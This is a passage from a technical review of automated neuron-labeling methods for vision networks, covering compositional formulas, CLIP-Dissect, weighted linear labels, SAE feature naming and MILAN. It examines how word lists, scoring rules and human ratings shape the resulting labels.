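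For unit 32, the longer formula scores higher but describes the unit worse. The best single-word label is "red", which is also how Mu and Andreas describe the unit. The three-word formula instead lists three places that are often red, so the reader has to infer the color. The search replaced the right word with these examples because the IoU rule puts colors at a disadvantage.

Longer formulas also make units look more specialized. With single words, "pool table" was the label of 15 different units, and only 42 percent of the labels used belonged to just one unit. With three words, 97 percent did, and with ten words every unit had its own label. Mu and Andreas see this as evidence that the units have significantly different functions. But I'd expect near-copies of a single unit to give much the same result, since a tiny difference in where two units fire can change one word out of ten.

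Mu and Andreas found better evidence that some formulas describe something the network uses. The unit for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the prediction "swimming hole". When they made the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", and the same happened in several other networks. This tests the formula's content rather than its overlap with the annotations, but they ran such tests for only a few units.

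### Formulas for sentence pairs

Mu and Andreas also tried the method on a language network that reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They probed it with 10,000 sentence pairs. The vocabulary was the 2,000 most common words and the parts of speech, each marked as occurring in the premise or in the hypothesis, plus four measures of how many words the two sentences share. They also added an operator that joined a word with the five words closest to it in meaning.

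Many of the formulas described crude shortcuts. Unit 39, for example, fires when the hypothesis contains "nobody" and pushes the network toward "contradiction". Mu and Andreas took the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" and changed the hypothesis from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". This changed the correct answer from "implies" to "neither", but the network answered "contradiction".

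Unit 473 has one of the highest scores in the paper, with an IoU of 0.586, yet Mu and Andreas mark its meaning as "unclear". Its formula covers pairs whose premise contains a noun and whose hypothesis doesn't contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Nearly every premise contains a noun because it describes a scene, so the formula covers most of the dataset. A unit that fires on more than half of all inputs can get a high IoU from such a formula, even if readers learn almost nothing from it.

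The vocabulary also affected what a high score meant. The correlation between a unit's score and the network's accuracy on inputs that activated it was 0.31 for image units but −0.60 for language units. Mu and Andreas attribute this difference to the concepts available. Their scene vocabulary consists of things that matter for recognizing scenes, while their language vocabulary consists mostly of single words, which are too simple for the task, so the units it describes best are those that rely on shortcuts.

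### What beam search misses

Beam search permanently discards a formula once enough others score higher, so it can miss a weak pair of words that would have become the best formula with a third word added. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents a search that always finds the highest-scoring formula up to a given length, and uses it to check the results of beam search.

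Their method rewrites the IoU as the overlap divided by the combined area of the region where the unit fires and whatever the formula covers outside it. For any unfinished formula, the labeler can work out the most overlap that further words could produce and the smallest area outside the unit's region, which together give a ceiling on the score of every formula that begins this way. A similar calculation gives a floor. If the ceiling for one unfinished formula is below the floor for another, the search can drop the first and all its extensions without scoring them. Because the ceiling is never too low, the search never discards the best formula.

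The calculation is exact for pixels with one label but only an estimate for pixels with several, such as those of a white table. This makes Broden a hard case, but the search still took about 96 minutes per unit on it, roughly the same as ordinary beam search.

La Rosa and Gilpin compared the two searches on three scene classifiers, with formulas of up to three words and a beam of five. Beam search missed the optimal formula for 9 percent of units in ResNet-18, 23 percent in AlexNet and 39 percent in DenseNet-161. Where the two searches disagreed, the optimal formulas had only slightly higher average IoU than those from beam search, at 0.077 versus 0.073 in ResNet-18 and 0.041 versus 0.039 in DenseNet-161.

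In about three quarters or more of the disagreements, the two formulas contained different words, so a gain of a few thousandths in IoU can be enough to replace one description of a unit with another. An optimal formula is still the best by the labeler's criterion, but these results suggest that many units have several formulas with nearly the same score, and that there is little reason to treat the highest-scoring one as the only description.

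Some formulas tie exactly. For one unit, beam search returned

(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room

and the optimal search returned

(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit

The first formula suggests that the unit fires on ball pits unless they're in dining rooms. But no image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the exclusion affects only flowers. The two formulas therefore pick out the same pixels and have the same IoU, and they differ only on images that the dataset doesn't contain. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second formula because it doesn't include an untested claim about ball pits, which seems right to me. But the score can't justify this preference, since it is the same for both formulas, and a reader who sees only the first can't tell that the images support the exclusion only for flowers.

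### Masks for any word the user names

People still have to outline each concept in each image before formulas can be built, which limits the vocabulary to the few image collections where this has been done. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replaced the annotators with an open-vocabulary segmentation model. Such a model takes an image and a list of words, which can include things that were not labeled in its training data, and assigns each pixel the word that fits best. The user writes the list, the model (CAT-Seg in most of their experiments) produces the masks, and beam search uses them to build formulas of up to three words. They also divided each unit's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and labeled each range separately.

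To see what the change does to the labels, they took a scene-trained ResNet-18 and the ADE20k images, for which human outlines exist, and gave the segmentation model the same list of words that the annotators had used. The scores hardly suffered. For the strongest activations, the average IoU was 0.070 with human masks and 0.079 with the model's masks. The words changed much more:

| Activation range | Share of words that the two versions have in common |
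|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 86% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 5 (strongest) | 56% |

Nearly half of the words differed for the strongest activations, which are the ones researchers usually label. Some differences are harmless, such as one unit's change from "cdplayer" to "videoplayer", which probably name the same objects. Others are mistakes by the segmentation model, which often marked vertical tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin also found units whose images share a visual pattern that had no accurate label in either version, so the two versions gave different poor substitutes. They estimate that 12 percent of the words differ because the annotators and the model worked at different levels of detail, for example with "mountain" in one version and "hill" in the other.

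Both versions used the same vocabulary, images and matching rule. They differed only in who decided which pixels each word applies to, and this changed many of the labels. Network Dissection's dictionary therefore consists of both a list of words and the annotators' decisions about where each word applies.

The method is most useful where no suitable outlines exist. La Rosa and Gilpin tested a network that identifies bird species. When they probed it with the human-annotated ADE20k scenes, one of the best-matching words was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, a very high score by the standards of these methods. The bird photographs used to train the network contain no pool tables, and La Rosa and Gilpin call the label a hallucination. I think the label may well be true, in that the matched unit fires on pool tables, but it explains very little about how the unit responds to birds. When they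 probed the network instead with bird photographs and a list of species, colors and body parts, the labels concerned birds, and 100 participants in a user study rated them much more relevant to the task (4.30 against 1.51 on a scale from 1 to 5).

The same study shows a weakness of human ratings. A third method used a segmentation model with a fixed list of everyday objects, and many of its labels for the bird network were simply "bird" or "animal". Participants gave this method's labels the highest marks for matching the images, 3.83 against 3.32 for the open-vocabulary labels, since "bird" is hard to call wrong when every picture shows a bird.

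Users can also revise the list after seeing the results. One unit in the scene network had a label built on "trade name" and "brand name", with an IoU of 0.093, but its images seemed to show shops and shop windows. La Rosa and Gilpin added these words, ran the segmentation again and got a higher-scoring formula. They argue that this can't distort the labels, because the search will ignore any new word that fits the unit worse than the old ones.

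This argument does not account for how the masks are made. The model assigns each pixel to the word on the list that fits it best, so a new word takes pixels away from the existing words. Adding "shop window" shrinks the mask for "window", and the score of a formula that contains "window" can rise or fall even though the unit has not changed. The safeguard also can't help with words that nobody thinks to add. Someone who suspects that a unit detects shops is more likely to try "shop" than "reflections on glass".

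### Where the choice of words ends up

Formulas make labels depend less on single gaps in the dictionary. For unit 106, a list of sports fields avoids the misleading impression given by "bullring" alone. But Mu and Andreas acknowledge that a feature missing from the annotations can't appear in a formula, and the search can only approximate it with other words. The reader then has to guess what those words have in common, and that guess is not scored. "Vertical rails" is a plausible summary of cradles, buses and fire escapes, but unlike the formula, it implies that the unit fires on garden fences and not on the smooth back of a bus.

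An open-vocabulary model could in principle test such guesses. A researcher could add "vertical rails" to the list and see whether it scores higher than the three words it replaces. This would turn part of the reader's judgment into a measurement, and it seems to me the most useful way to combine the two methods. But La Rosa and Gilpin report that current segmentation models are weak on visual patterns, which the human annotators also left out. A low score for "vertical rails" might therefore mean only that the model can't find rails.

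## CLIP-Dissect: matching units to a word list of the researcher's choice

The methods described so far need an outline of what each word names in each image, drawn by an annotator or a segmentation model. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) instead uses CLIP to score how well each word fits an image as a whole. Because the images need no annotations, researchers can choose them separately from the words and use any text as the vocabulary.

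The vocabulary is a text file with one concept per line. The repository for *CLIP-Dissect* includes lists of 3,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. The shortest comes from a website for people learning English, and the other two come from a public file of common English words. Oikarinen and Weng use the 20,000-word list unless they say otherwise. Their method labels five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection needs more than four hours, so relabeling the layers with another list takes little time.

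### How the method picks a word

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, which produce similar vectors for an image and its caption. The labeler first runs every probing image through the image network and every word on the list through the text network. The inner product of an image's vector *I* and a word's vector *T* measures how well the word fits the image:

*P*(*x*, *t*) = *I*ₓ · *T*ₜ

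This gives a table of CLIP's estimates, with one row per image and one column per word. For 50,000 images and 20,000 words, the table has a billion entries.

Next, the labeler runs the same images through the network under study and records the activation of unit *k* on each one. If the unit is a channel, the labeler averages the values in its grid. This gives a list, *q*ₖ, with one number per image.

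Finally, the labeler compares *q*ₖ with each column of the table, and the word whose column is most similar becomes the label. Accuracy depends heavily on the rule used to measure similarity. Oikarinen and Weng tried four rules on the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet's validation images as the probing dataset and its class names as the word list. Cosine similarity, the simplest rule, picked the right name for 16 percent of units, while the best rule, SoftWPMI, did so for 95 percent. They think cosine similarity does badly because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit.

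### The SoftWPMI score

SoftWPMI is a variant of weighted pointwise mutual information. A word scores higher if it fits the images that activate the unit most, and lower if it also fits the top images of many other units.

The labeler first turns each row of the table into probabilities:

*p*(*t* | *x*) = exp(*a* · *P*(*x*, *t*)) / Σₛ exp(*a* · *P*(*x*, *s*))

The denominator sums over every word *s* on the list, so the probabilities for one image add up to 1, an operation called a softmax. The constant *a*, the temperature, controls how much the probability concentrates on the best-matching words. Oikarinen and Weng set it to 10.

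In the simpler rule, WPMI, the labeler takes a fixed set *B*ₖ of the unit's most activating images and multiplies the word's probabilities on them. But nobody knows how many images belong in the set, and the right number may differ between units. SoftWPMI therefore gives each image a probability of belonging to *B*ₖ, which falls in even steps from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth and is zero for all others. The score is

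score(*t*, *k*) = Σₓ log(1 + *p*(*x* ∈ *B*ₖ) · (*p*(*t* | *x*) − 1)) − λ log *p*(*t*)

with λ = 1. The last term, *p*(*t*), is the average of the same quantity (before the logarithm) over all the units in the layer.

An image that is certain to belong to *B*ₖ contributes log *p*(*t* | *x*) to a word's score, and an image that is certain not to belong contributes nothing. No image is quite certain to belong, so a single bad match can't rule out a word. If CLIP gives a word a probability of zero on the unit's top image, the product shrinks to 0.002 of its value rather than to zero. This helps because the top hundred images often include wrong ones. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so even a unit that detects one class perfectly has at least 50 images of other things in its top hundred.

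The last term also makes a unit's score depend on the other units in its layer. If half of them fire on dogs, "dog" has a high average and scores low for each of those units, so a less obvious word may become the label. The label is therefore the word that sets a unit apart from the rest of its layer, which can differ from the word that best describes what it fires on.

### Scores that depend on the whole list

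Suppose the list contains only "dog" and "cat", and CLIP gives a photograph a similarity of 0.30 for "dog" and 0.20 for "cat". With a temperature of 10, the probability of "dog" is

*e*³ / (*e*³ + *e*²) = 20.1 / 27.5 = 0.73

Now add "puppy", which CLIP also scores at 0.30. The probability of "dog" becomes

*e*³ / (*e*³ + *e*³ + *e*²) = 20.1 / 47.6 = 0.42

"Dog" has lost probability because another word on the list fits equally well, while the photograph, the unit and CLIP's similarity for "dog" are unchanged.

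The length of the list has an even larger effect. If all words fit an image equally well, each would have a probability of 0.00005 on a 20,000-word list and 0.001 on a 1,000-word list. Suppose a word's probability is a third higher on each of a unit's top hundred images than it usually is for units in that layer, which corresponds to a CLIP similarity about 0.03 higher. With the settings above, the word scores about 0.16 if it competes with 20,000 equally fitting words and about 2.7 if it competes with 1,000. A score or cutoff is therefore meaningful only for the word list it was based on.

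Adding words can also change which of the original words scores highest. With thousands of words, each probability is tiny, and a word's score is roughly a weighted sum of its probabilities on the top images. Suppose a unit fires equally on dogs and boats, and "dog" and "boat" have the same score. If the researcher adds the names of a hundred dog breeds, "dog" loses much of its probability on the dog pictures, while "boat" loses less on the boat pictures. CLIP-Dissect may then label the unit "boat".

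Network Dissection doesn't have this problem, because the IoU between a unit and "dog" is the same whether or not the dictionary contains "puppy". Adding a word changes a unit's label only if the new word has the highest IoU with that unit.

### Five lists for the same units

Oikarinen and Weng tested labels without relying on human judgment by using the output units of an ImageNet classifier. Each output unit stands for one class, so they took the class name as its true label. They then measured how close each generated label was to the class name with a sentence-embedding model, which turns a text into a vector. A similarity of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. In the table, only the word list changes, while the network, the probing images (ImageNet's validation set) and the matching rule stay the same.

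| Word list | Similarity to the class name |
|---|---|
| Broden's words | 0.42 |
| 3,000 common English words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common English words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common English words | 0.53 |
| 1,000 ImageNet class names | 0.97 |

The last list does so well because it contains the true label of every output unit. For the sea lion unit, the labeler can choose "sea lion" from the list's thousand strings. A list of common single words has no such entry, so the labeler can do no better than "seal" or "lion", and its label gets a lower similarity score even if it picks the best word available.

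The score of 0.53 therefore reflects both cases where the labeler chose a bad word and cases where the list had no good one. Oikarinen and Weng could have separated the two by finding the word on the list closest to each class name, which would give the highest score any labeler could reach with that list. They recognize the problem in their other measure, the share of exactly correct labels, which they compute only when the list contains the class names.

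The list of class names is also the least realistic of the five. Researchers label hidden units because they don't know what the units respond to, so they can't be sure that a list includes the answer. The results with common words are probably a better guide for hidden units, although training ties each output unit to one named class and a hidden unit may have no name.

The choice of probing images also affects similarity. With the 20,000-word list, similarity falls from 0.53 to 0.39 if the images come from Broden, and to 0.37 if they come from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. These drops are larger than the gain from lengthening the list from 3,000 to 20,000 words.

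Oikarinen and Weng also compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection on a scene classifier with 365 output units. They considered only the 267 units whose class names appear in Broden, and gave both methods Broden's words and images. Network Dissection found the exact name for 44 percent of these units and CLIP-Dissect for 58 percent, even though only Network Dissection used the human annotations. Since the words were the same, CLIP-Dissect's advantage here comes from its matching rule and from CLIP.

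### A cutoff of 0.16

Oikarinen and Weng used human ratings to set a cutoff for which hidden units have a usable label. Two evaluators rated 50 random units from each of five layers in two networks, a ResNet-18 trained on scenes and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They looked at each unit's ten most activating images and judged whether the label matched, with "yes" scored as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The average score was 0.655.

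Oikarinen and Weng then chose a SoftWPMI score of 0.16 as the cutoff, the lowest at which the units above it had an average rating of at least 0.75. By this standard, 69.7 percent of units in ResNet-18 and 77.8 percent in ResNet-50 are "interpretable". They conclude that around 20 to 30 percent of neurons have no simple explanation.

The score does track label quality, since units above the cutoff had an average rating of 0.75 and the rest only 0.53. But an average of 0.53 means the labels below the cutoff were about half right, so calling these units uninterpretable goes too far. The target of 0.75 is a choice, and a stricter one would have lowered the percentage of units counted as interpretable.

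The percentage also depends on which units the researcher counts. Since the overall average is 0.655 and the groups above and below the cutoff average about 0.75 and 0.53, only about 58 percent of the *rated* units were above the cutoff. The gap probably arises because the evaluators rated equal numbers of units from each layer, while the networks have far more units in their later layers.

The cutoff doesn't transfer to another list, either. By the arithmetic above, a word on a 1,000-word list would reach 0.16 if CLIP's similarity were just 0.002 above its usual level, while a word on the original list would need to be 0.03 above. Nearly every unit would pass. A researcher who wants a cutoff for a new list has to collect new ratings or compare the scores with those of units whose activations have been shuffled.

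In a larger test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, three raters per unit judged labels for up to 200 units in each layer, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The labels averaged 3.57. As a check, Oikarinen and Weng gave ten units per layer labels drawn at random from the list, and these averaged 2.61. The real labels are clearly better, covering about 40 percent of the distance from the random labels to a perfect score. But a random word should score close to 1, so raters seem to be lenient about labels that don't fit.

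Both studies used only the ten most activating images. Oikarinen and Weng looked further and found that descriptions tended to match images from the top 0.1 percent of activations quite well, but the top 1 percent and top 5 percent began to include quite different things. Descriptions of colors continued to match better than descriptions of complex concepts, partly because the probing dataset contains few images of any one complex concept, so the wider ranges must include images of other things.

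### "Underwater" for blue

CLIP-Dissect sometimes picks the wrong word even when a better one is almost certainly on the list. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, it labeled neuron 16 "underwater", though it probably responds to blue, and neuron 28 "zebra", though it probably detects stripes. Neuron 24 responds to white backgrounds, which the method missed entirely.

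These errors follow from scoring each image as a whole. If the bluest images are mostly underwater photographs, "underwater" fits them as well as "blue" does, and CLIP's scores can't show that the neuron responds to the color alone. Network Dissection could do better here, since it checks where in the image a unit fires. A first-layer neuron takes input from only a few pixels at a time, so it can't recognize a zebra. Someone who knows this will read "zebra" as a hint at stripes, but someone who takes the label literally will think the first layer already detects animals.

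The human annotators who described the same neurons for an earlier study also called neuron 16 "underwater". People who describe the common subject of a unit's top images can make the same mistake as CLIP.

CLIP-Dissect labeled neuron 2 in the same layer "music". Neither the human annotators nor MILAN, a model trained to write captions for units, found a clear concept for it, and Oikarinen and Weng count it as uninterpretable. The 20,000-word list contains many words like "music" that don't name anything visible. The abstract labels that Yan and colleagues got from CLIP-Dissect may come from similar words on their list.

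### Herons found without any birds

CLIP-Dissect can also correctly label units for concepts that never appear in the probing images. Oikarinen and Weng labeled the output units of ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100 images, which include no dogs or birds. The method still found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. For example, it correctly labeled the units for the little blue heron and the great white heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Methods that use IoU can't do this, because a concept that never appears in the images has an IoU of zero.

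CLIP-Dissect can label a unit "heron" even if none of its top images show a heron. The images only have to resemble a heron, by CLIP's measure, more than the other units' top images do. If the classifier and CLIP agree on which dolphin pictures look slightly heron-like, the unit can get the right name. This is a real success, because the two models learned separately and a random guess among a thousand names would almost never be right.

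The label also depends on the word list. CLIP-Dissect can choose "little blue heron" only if the list contains it, so these labels must come from a list that includes species names, presumably ImageNet's classes. With a list of everyday words, the same dolphin pictures would more likely have produced "dolphin" or "ocean". Because the pictures contain no herons, nobody could confirm the label by looking at them. More than 60 percent of the dog and bird units got a wrong name in this test, and hidden units would have no class names to show which labels were wrong.

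CLIP-Dissect is also limited by what CLIP can recognize. Oikarinen and Weng warn that the method may fail on specialized material, such as astronomical images. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) addresses this problem for breast X-rays. CLIP was probably trained on few medical images and never on radiology reports, so even if a radiologist wrote an excellent list of findings, CLIP could not reliably tell which images show them. The study therefore replaces CLIP with Mammo-CLIP, a similar model trained on mammograms and their reports. With this type of labeler, the effective vocabulary consists of the listed words that the model can recognize in images.

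### Weighted sums of words

SoftWPMI considers only a unit's top hundred images. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off the units of ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The hundred most activating images accounted for about 1.5 percent of a unit's total effect, the top tenth for 31 percent and the top half for 77 percent. So even a perfect label for the top hundred images would describe only a small part of the unit's effect on the network.

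Their alternative is a label that predicts the activation on every image. It consists of a few words with weights, and the predicted activation is

*s*(*x*) = *w*₁ · *p*(*c*₁ | *x*) + *w*₂ · *p*(*c*₂ | *x*) + …

where *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that concept *c* appears in image *x*. One version takes these probabilities from existing annotations. The other uses SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP whose designers trained it to decide separately for each text whether it fits an image. There is no softmax over the list, so "dog" and "puppy" can both have a probability of 0.9, and adding one doesn't reduce the other. Oikarinen and Weng made this choice because most images contain several concepts.

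The method first fits a regression over the whole word list that pushes most weights to zero. It then builds the label one word at a time from the words with the largest weights, stopping at ten words or when no new word raises the correlation with the unit's real activations by more than 0.02. Labels for ResNet-50 average 4.7 words.

Neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50, for example, responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and CLIP-Dissect and the other older methods describe only these. It responds more weakly to dog-like animals, which the weighted label also includes. The neuron therefore looks polysemantic under the weighted label but monosemantic under the older ones. Whether it is polysemantic depends on whether the two groups count as separate concepts, since huskies and sled dogs often appear in pictures of snow.

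*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) gives a unit several labels by sorting the image patches that activate it most into clusters and assigning each cluster the two best-fitting concepts from a fixed list. For neuron 37 of a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model, the labels include "Short Dense Coat", where older methods may offer only "Dog". Unlike "Dog", "Short Dense Coat" predicts that the neuron will respond to a seal but not to a long-haired dog. The clusters determine how many functions the unit seems to have, and the list determines how specifically each function can be described.

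### Three lists and two models

Oikarinen and Weng tested their weighted labels by simulation, a method borrowed from work on language models. A second, larger SigLIP model receives the label and a new image and predicts how strongly the unit will activate. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations over 10,000 images not used to choose the label. For the last block of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's single-word labels scored 0.187 on average, and the weighted labels scored 0.377.

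They then changed the word list, and in a separate test the image-text model that supplies the probabilities:

| Word list | Image-text model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8,438 entries: ImageNet class names, Broden's words and common nouns | SigLIP | 0.377 |
| 20,000 common English words | SigLIP | 0.356 |
| 1,000 ImageNet class names | SigLIP | 0.338 |
| 8,438 entries, as in the first row | CLIP | 0.324 |

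The longest word list doesn't score highest. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that it contains too much noise and lacks some of the precise terms that help with ImageNet images. The list of class names, which scored 0.97 on the output units, scores lowest here. It suited the output units because they stand for exactly those classes, but hidden units also respond to things that no class name covers.

The differences between lists are also much smaller than in the earlier test, with a gap of 0.04 between the best and the worst, partly because the label can combine words. If the list lacks "pet", a sum of "cat" and "dog" does nearly as well, much like the list of sports fields that Mu and Andreas found for one of their units. In addition, the earlier test measured how close the words were to a known name, while this one measures only how well they predict activations, so two lists could produce similar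 correlations with quite different labels. The choice of list has a modest effect on prediction, but the scores don't measure whether someone reading the labels would interpret the units the same way.

Replacing SigLIP with CLIP lowers performance more than any change of word list. The lists contain the same strings for every model, but the models differ in which images they match to each string. La Rosa and Gilpin found a similar difference between human and machine outlines.

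The scores also depend on which model is used as the simulator. The explainer and the simulator both come from the SigLIP family, so they might share errors about what a word means. When Oikarinen and Weng used a CLIP model as the simulator instead, the score for the weighted labels fell from 0.377 to 0.296 and the score for CLIP-Dissect's labels fell from 0.187 to 0.173. The weighted labels still scored higher, but their score fell the most, so part of their original lead came from using related models.

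A correct label can also get a poor score if the simulator doesn't understand it. For example, "leporid", the category for the rabbit and hare family in ImageNet's hierarchy, would be an accurate label for a rabbit unit, but Oikarinen and Weng mention it as a term that is hard for a simulator to understand from the name alone.

Even the best correlations leave most of a unit's behavior unexplained. In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced a unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well the network still worked. A score of 0 is equivalent to always using the unit's average activation, and 1 is a perfect prediction. The weighted labels scored 0.073 and CLIP-Dissect's labels 0.022. Oikarinen and Weng list weak explanations and a weak simulator as possible causes, but believe that much of the difficulty lies in neurons that have no simple explanation. Any of these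 could lower the score, so a low score alone doesn't show that a unit is meaningless.

### Renaming a feature by editing the list

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) applied a word list to a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Their method shows the effect of a single word most clearly. They trained the SAE on the output of CLIP's image network, using a large collection of web images. The SAE has 8,192 features, eight times the number of entries in its input vector.

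Each SAE feature has a dictionary vector, the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt activations when it is active. Because these activations are CLIP's image vectors, a dictionary vector lies in the same space as CLIP's vectors for words. Rao and colleagues therefore name a feature *c* by looking up the nearest word:

name(*c*) = the word *v* in the list that maximizes cos(*p*_c, *T*(*v*))

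where *p*_c is the dictionary vector and *T*(*v*) is CLIP's vector for the word. The list is again the 20,000 common English words. Naming requires no probing images, and no softmax ties the words together. Adding a word can therefore rename a feature only if the new word is closer than the old one, and deleting a word affects only the features that had it as their name.

Rao and colleagues took pairs of features that had the same name but visibly different top images, and edited the list:

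| | Feature pair 1 | Feature pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original list | "bridge" and "bridge" | "tree" and "tree" |
| More specific names added | "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" | "christmas tree" and "tree in field" |
| Shared name deleted | "prague" and "lisbon" | "ornaments" and "branches" |

With the original list, each pair looks like two copies of the same feature. The added names show that the SAE had already separated the two kinds of bridge. After the deletion, the bridge features look like detectors of European cities. Rao and colleagues point out that Prague has a prominent arch bridge and Lisbon a prominent suspension bridge, so the substitute labels make sense to someone who already knows what the features respond to. Someone who sees only the label "lisbon" would expect the feature to fire on the city's trams and tiled houses.

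Only the word list changes in this experiment, so it must be what caused the new names. However, the paper shows only a few selected pairs and doesn't report how many of the 8,192 features share a name or would get a different one from a larger list. Rao and colleagues suggest that users can choose the list to control how detailed the names are. That works if users also look at the images, because the name "bridge" alone doesn't show that the list lacks a better one.

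To check the names, Rao and colleagues showed 22 people 24 units, of which 15 were SAE features and 9 were entries of CLIP's image vector labeled by CLIP-Dissect. For each unit, participants saw twelve top images and judged whether the images shared a concept that people can understand and whether the word described it. The two answers distinguish a unit that looks meaningless from one that has the wrong word, which the usual single question about the label can't do.

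The SAE features got higher ratings for consistency than the entries of CLIP's vector. In both groups, consistency fell as units matched their words less closely, so a poor match was a useful warning that the unit might not have a clear concept. But some features had consistent images and an inaccurate name, which Rao and colleagues suggest may be due to the vocabulary. The study covered too few units to show how common this is.

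Rao and colleagues also tested the names by using them to edit a small classifier, which they had trained to tell land birds from water birds using five SAE features for each class. In the training photographs, land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water, so the classifier could rely on the background. They sorted the ten feature names by hand. "Sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "gull" and "ducks" were bird concepts, and the other five, "forest", "beach", "canoeing", "landing" and "clic", were not. Keeping only the features with bird names raised accuracy on land birds in front of water from 71 to 87 percent, while keeping only the others lowered it to 29 percent.

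This is better evidence than a rating, since the names correctly predicted what would happen when the features were removed, but the test is coarse. A feature called "sparrow" could respond to any small brown bird and still be grouped correctly. The name "clic", which isn't an English word, didn't affect the grouping because anything that isn't a bird went into the other group.

*CFM* (2026) also names each feature with the nearest word from a fixed list, but accounts for some features being special cases of others. Before looking up a name, it adjusts the narrower feature's dictionary vector using the broader feature's vector. Human annotators named the features in one or two words of their own, and the automatic names were closer to these than random names were. Because the annotators weren't limited to the list, this comparison can in principle show that the list lacks a word, which a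 rating of the given label often can't.

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses CLIP-Dissect as a labeler. It also trains an additional encoder whose units have to reproduce CLIP's predictions for a set of concepts the researcher chose beforehand. These units should match their names well because they were trained to, but the match is no evidence that the original network had units for those concepts.

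## MILAN and its successors: captions written by a trained model

CLIP-Dissect lets researchers choose the word list, but it can only label a unit with words on that list. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, which uses a captioning model instead of a list. The model takes the image regions that activate a unit and generates a short description, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects".

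### How MILAN chooses a description

MILAN represents a unit *k* by its *exemplar set*, the image regions that activate it above a threshold:

*E*ₖ = {*x* : *a*ₖ(*x*) > *η*ₖ}

In practice, MILAN keeps the 15 images with the strongest responses and masks everything except the places where the unit exceeds the 99th percentile of its activations. It then looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information with this set:

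label(*k*) = the description *d* that maximizes log *p*(*d* | *E*ₖ) − log *p*(*d*)

The first term is the probability that a person would describe these regions with *d*. The second is the probability that a person would use *d* for any unit at all. Subtracting it discourages generic wording, because people write generic phrases about many units. Suppose a unit responds to the noses of dogs, and the two models behind the formula give these invented probabilities:

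| Description | *p*(*d* given *E*ₖ) | *p*(*d*) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "animals" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 |
| "dog noses" | 0.04 | 0.001 | 40 |

An ordinary captioner would label this unit "animals", but the formula gives "dog noses", a caption 40 times as likely for this unit as for units in general.

MILAN, however, uses a weaker version. Full subtraction also penalizes common words such as "the" and leads to clumsy phrases, so Hernandez and colleagues multiply log *p*(*d*) by 0.2. With that weight, a description 50 times rarer gains only a factor of about 2.2 (50 to the power 0.2), and "animals" scores highest again in the example. MILAN also scores only the 50 or so descriptions that its captioner gives high probability, so the subtraction can reorder the candidates but can't add a better one.

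### The annotators' vocabulary

To train the captioner, Hernandez and colleagues collected descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven networks: four image classifiers, two image generators and a vision transformer trained without labels. The networks had learned from ImageNet or from Places365, a collection of scene photographs. Three people on Amazon Mechanical Turk described each unit, taking about 30 seconds per description. The captioner learned to write only from the resulting dataset, MILANNOTATIONS. A second small model, trained on the same text, estimates *p*(*d*).

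MILAN's vocabulary is therefore limited to the words these workers wrote about these seven networks. The annotators used about 4,600 different words, while MILAN used about 1,000 in tests on units left out of training. Its descriptions were also shorter, averaging 2.7 words against the annotators' 4.5, and contained twice the proportion of adjectives. A version trained only on the ImageNet networks used 271 different words to describe 10,272 units of the Places365 networks.

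Several of MILAN's mistakes look like vocabulary problems. It gave the label "noodle dishes" to a unit whose images included brass instruments, and "similar color patterns" to a unit that a person had described as "sea life". The second unit belongs to an image generator, and Hernandez and colleagues attribute the vague label to a concept missing from the training set. MILAN's description of a unit that fires on dog faces and cupcakes also omits the cupcakes, which makes a polysemantic unit look monosemantic.

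### How well MILAN generalizes

Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN by training it on some of the annotated units and comparing its descriptions of the others with the ones people had written. They scored the similarity with BERTScore, which estimates how close two texts are in meaning by comparing vectors for their words.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of a network's units | the other 10% | 0.28 to 0.52 |
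| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| convolutional networks | vision transformer | 0.34 |
| ImageNet networks | Places365 networks | 0.30 |
| Places365 networks | ImageNet networks | 0.33 |
| classifiers | image generators | 0.34 |
| image generators | classifiers | 0.27 |

With one classifier left out at a time, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, against 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. The same captioner without the *p*(*d*) term scored between 0.27 and 0.34, so subtracting that term helps, though the gain was only 0.01 on one network.

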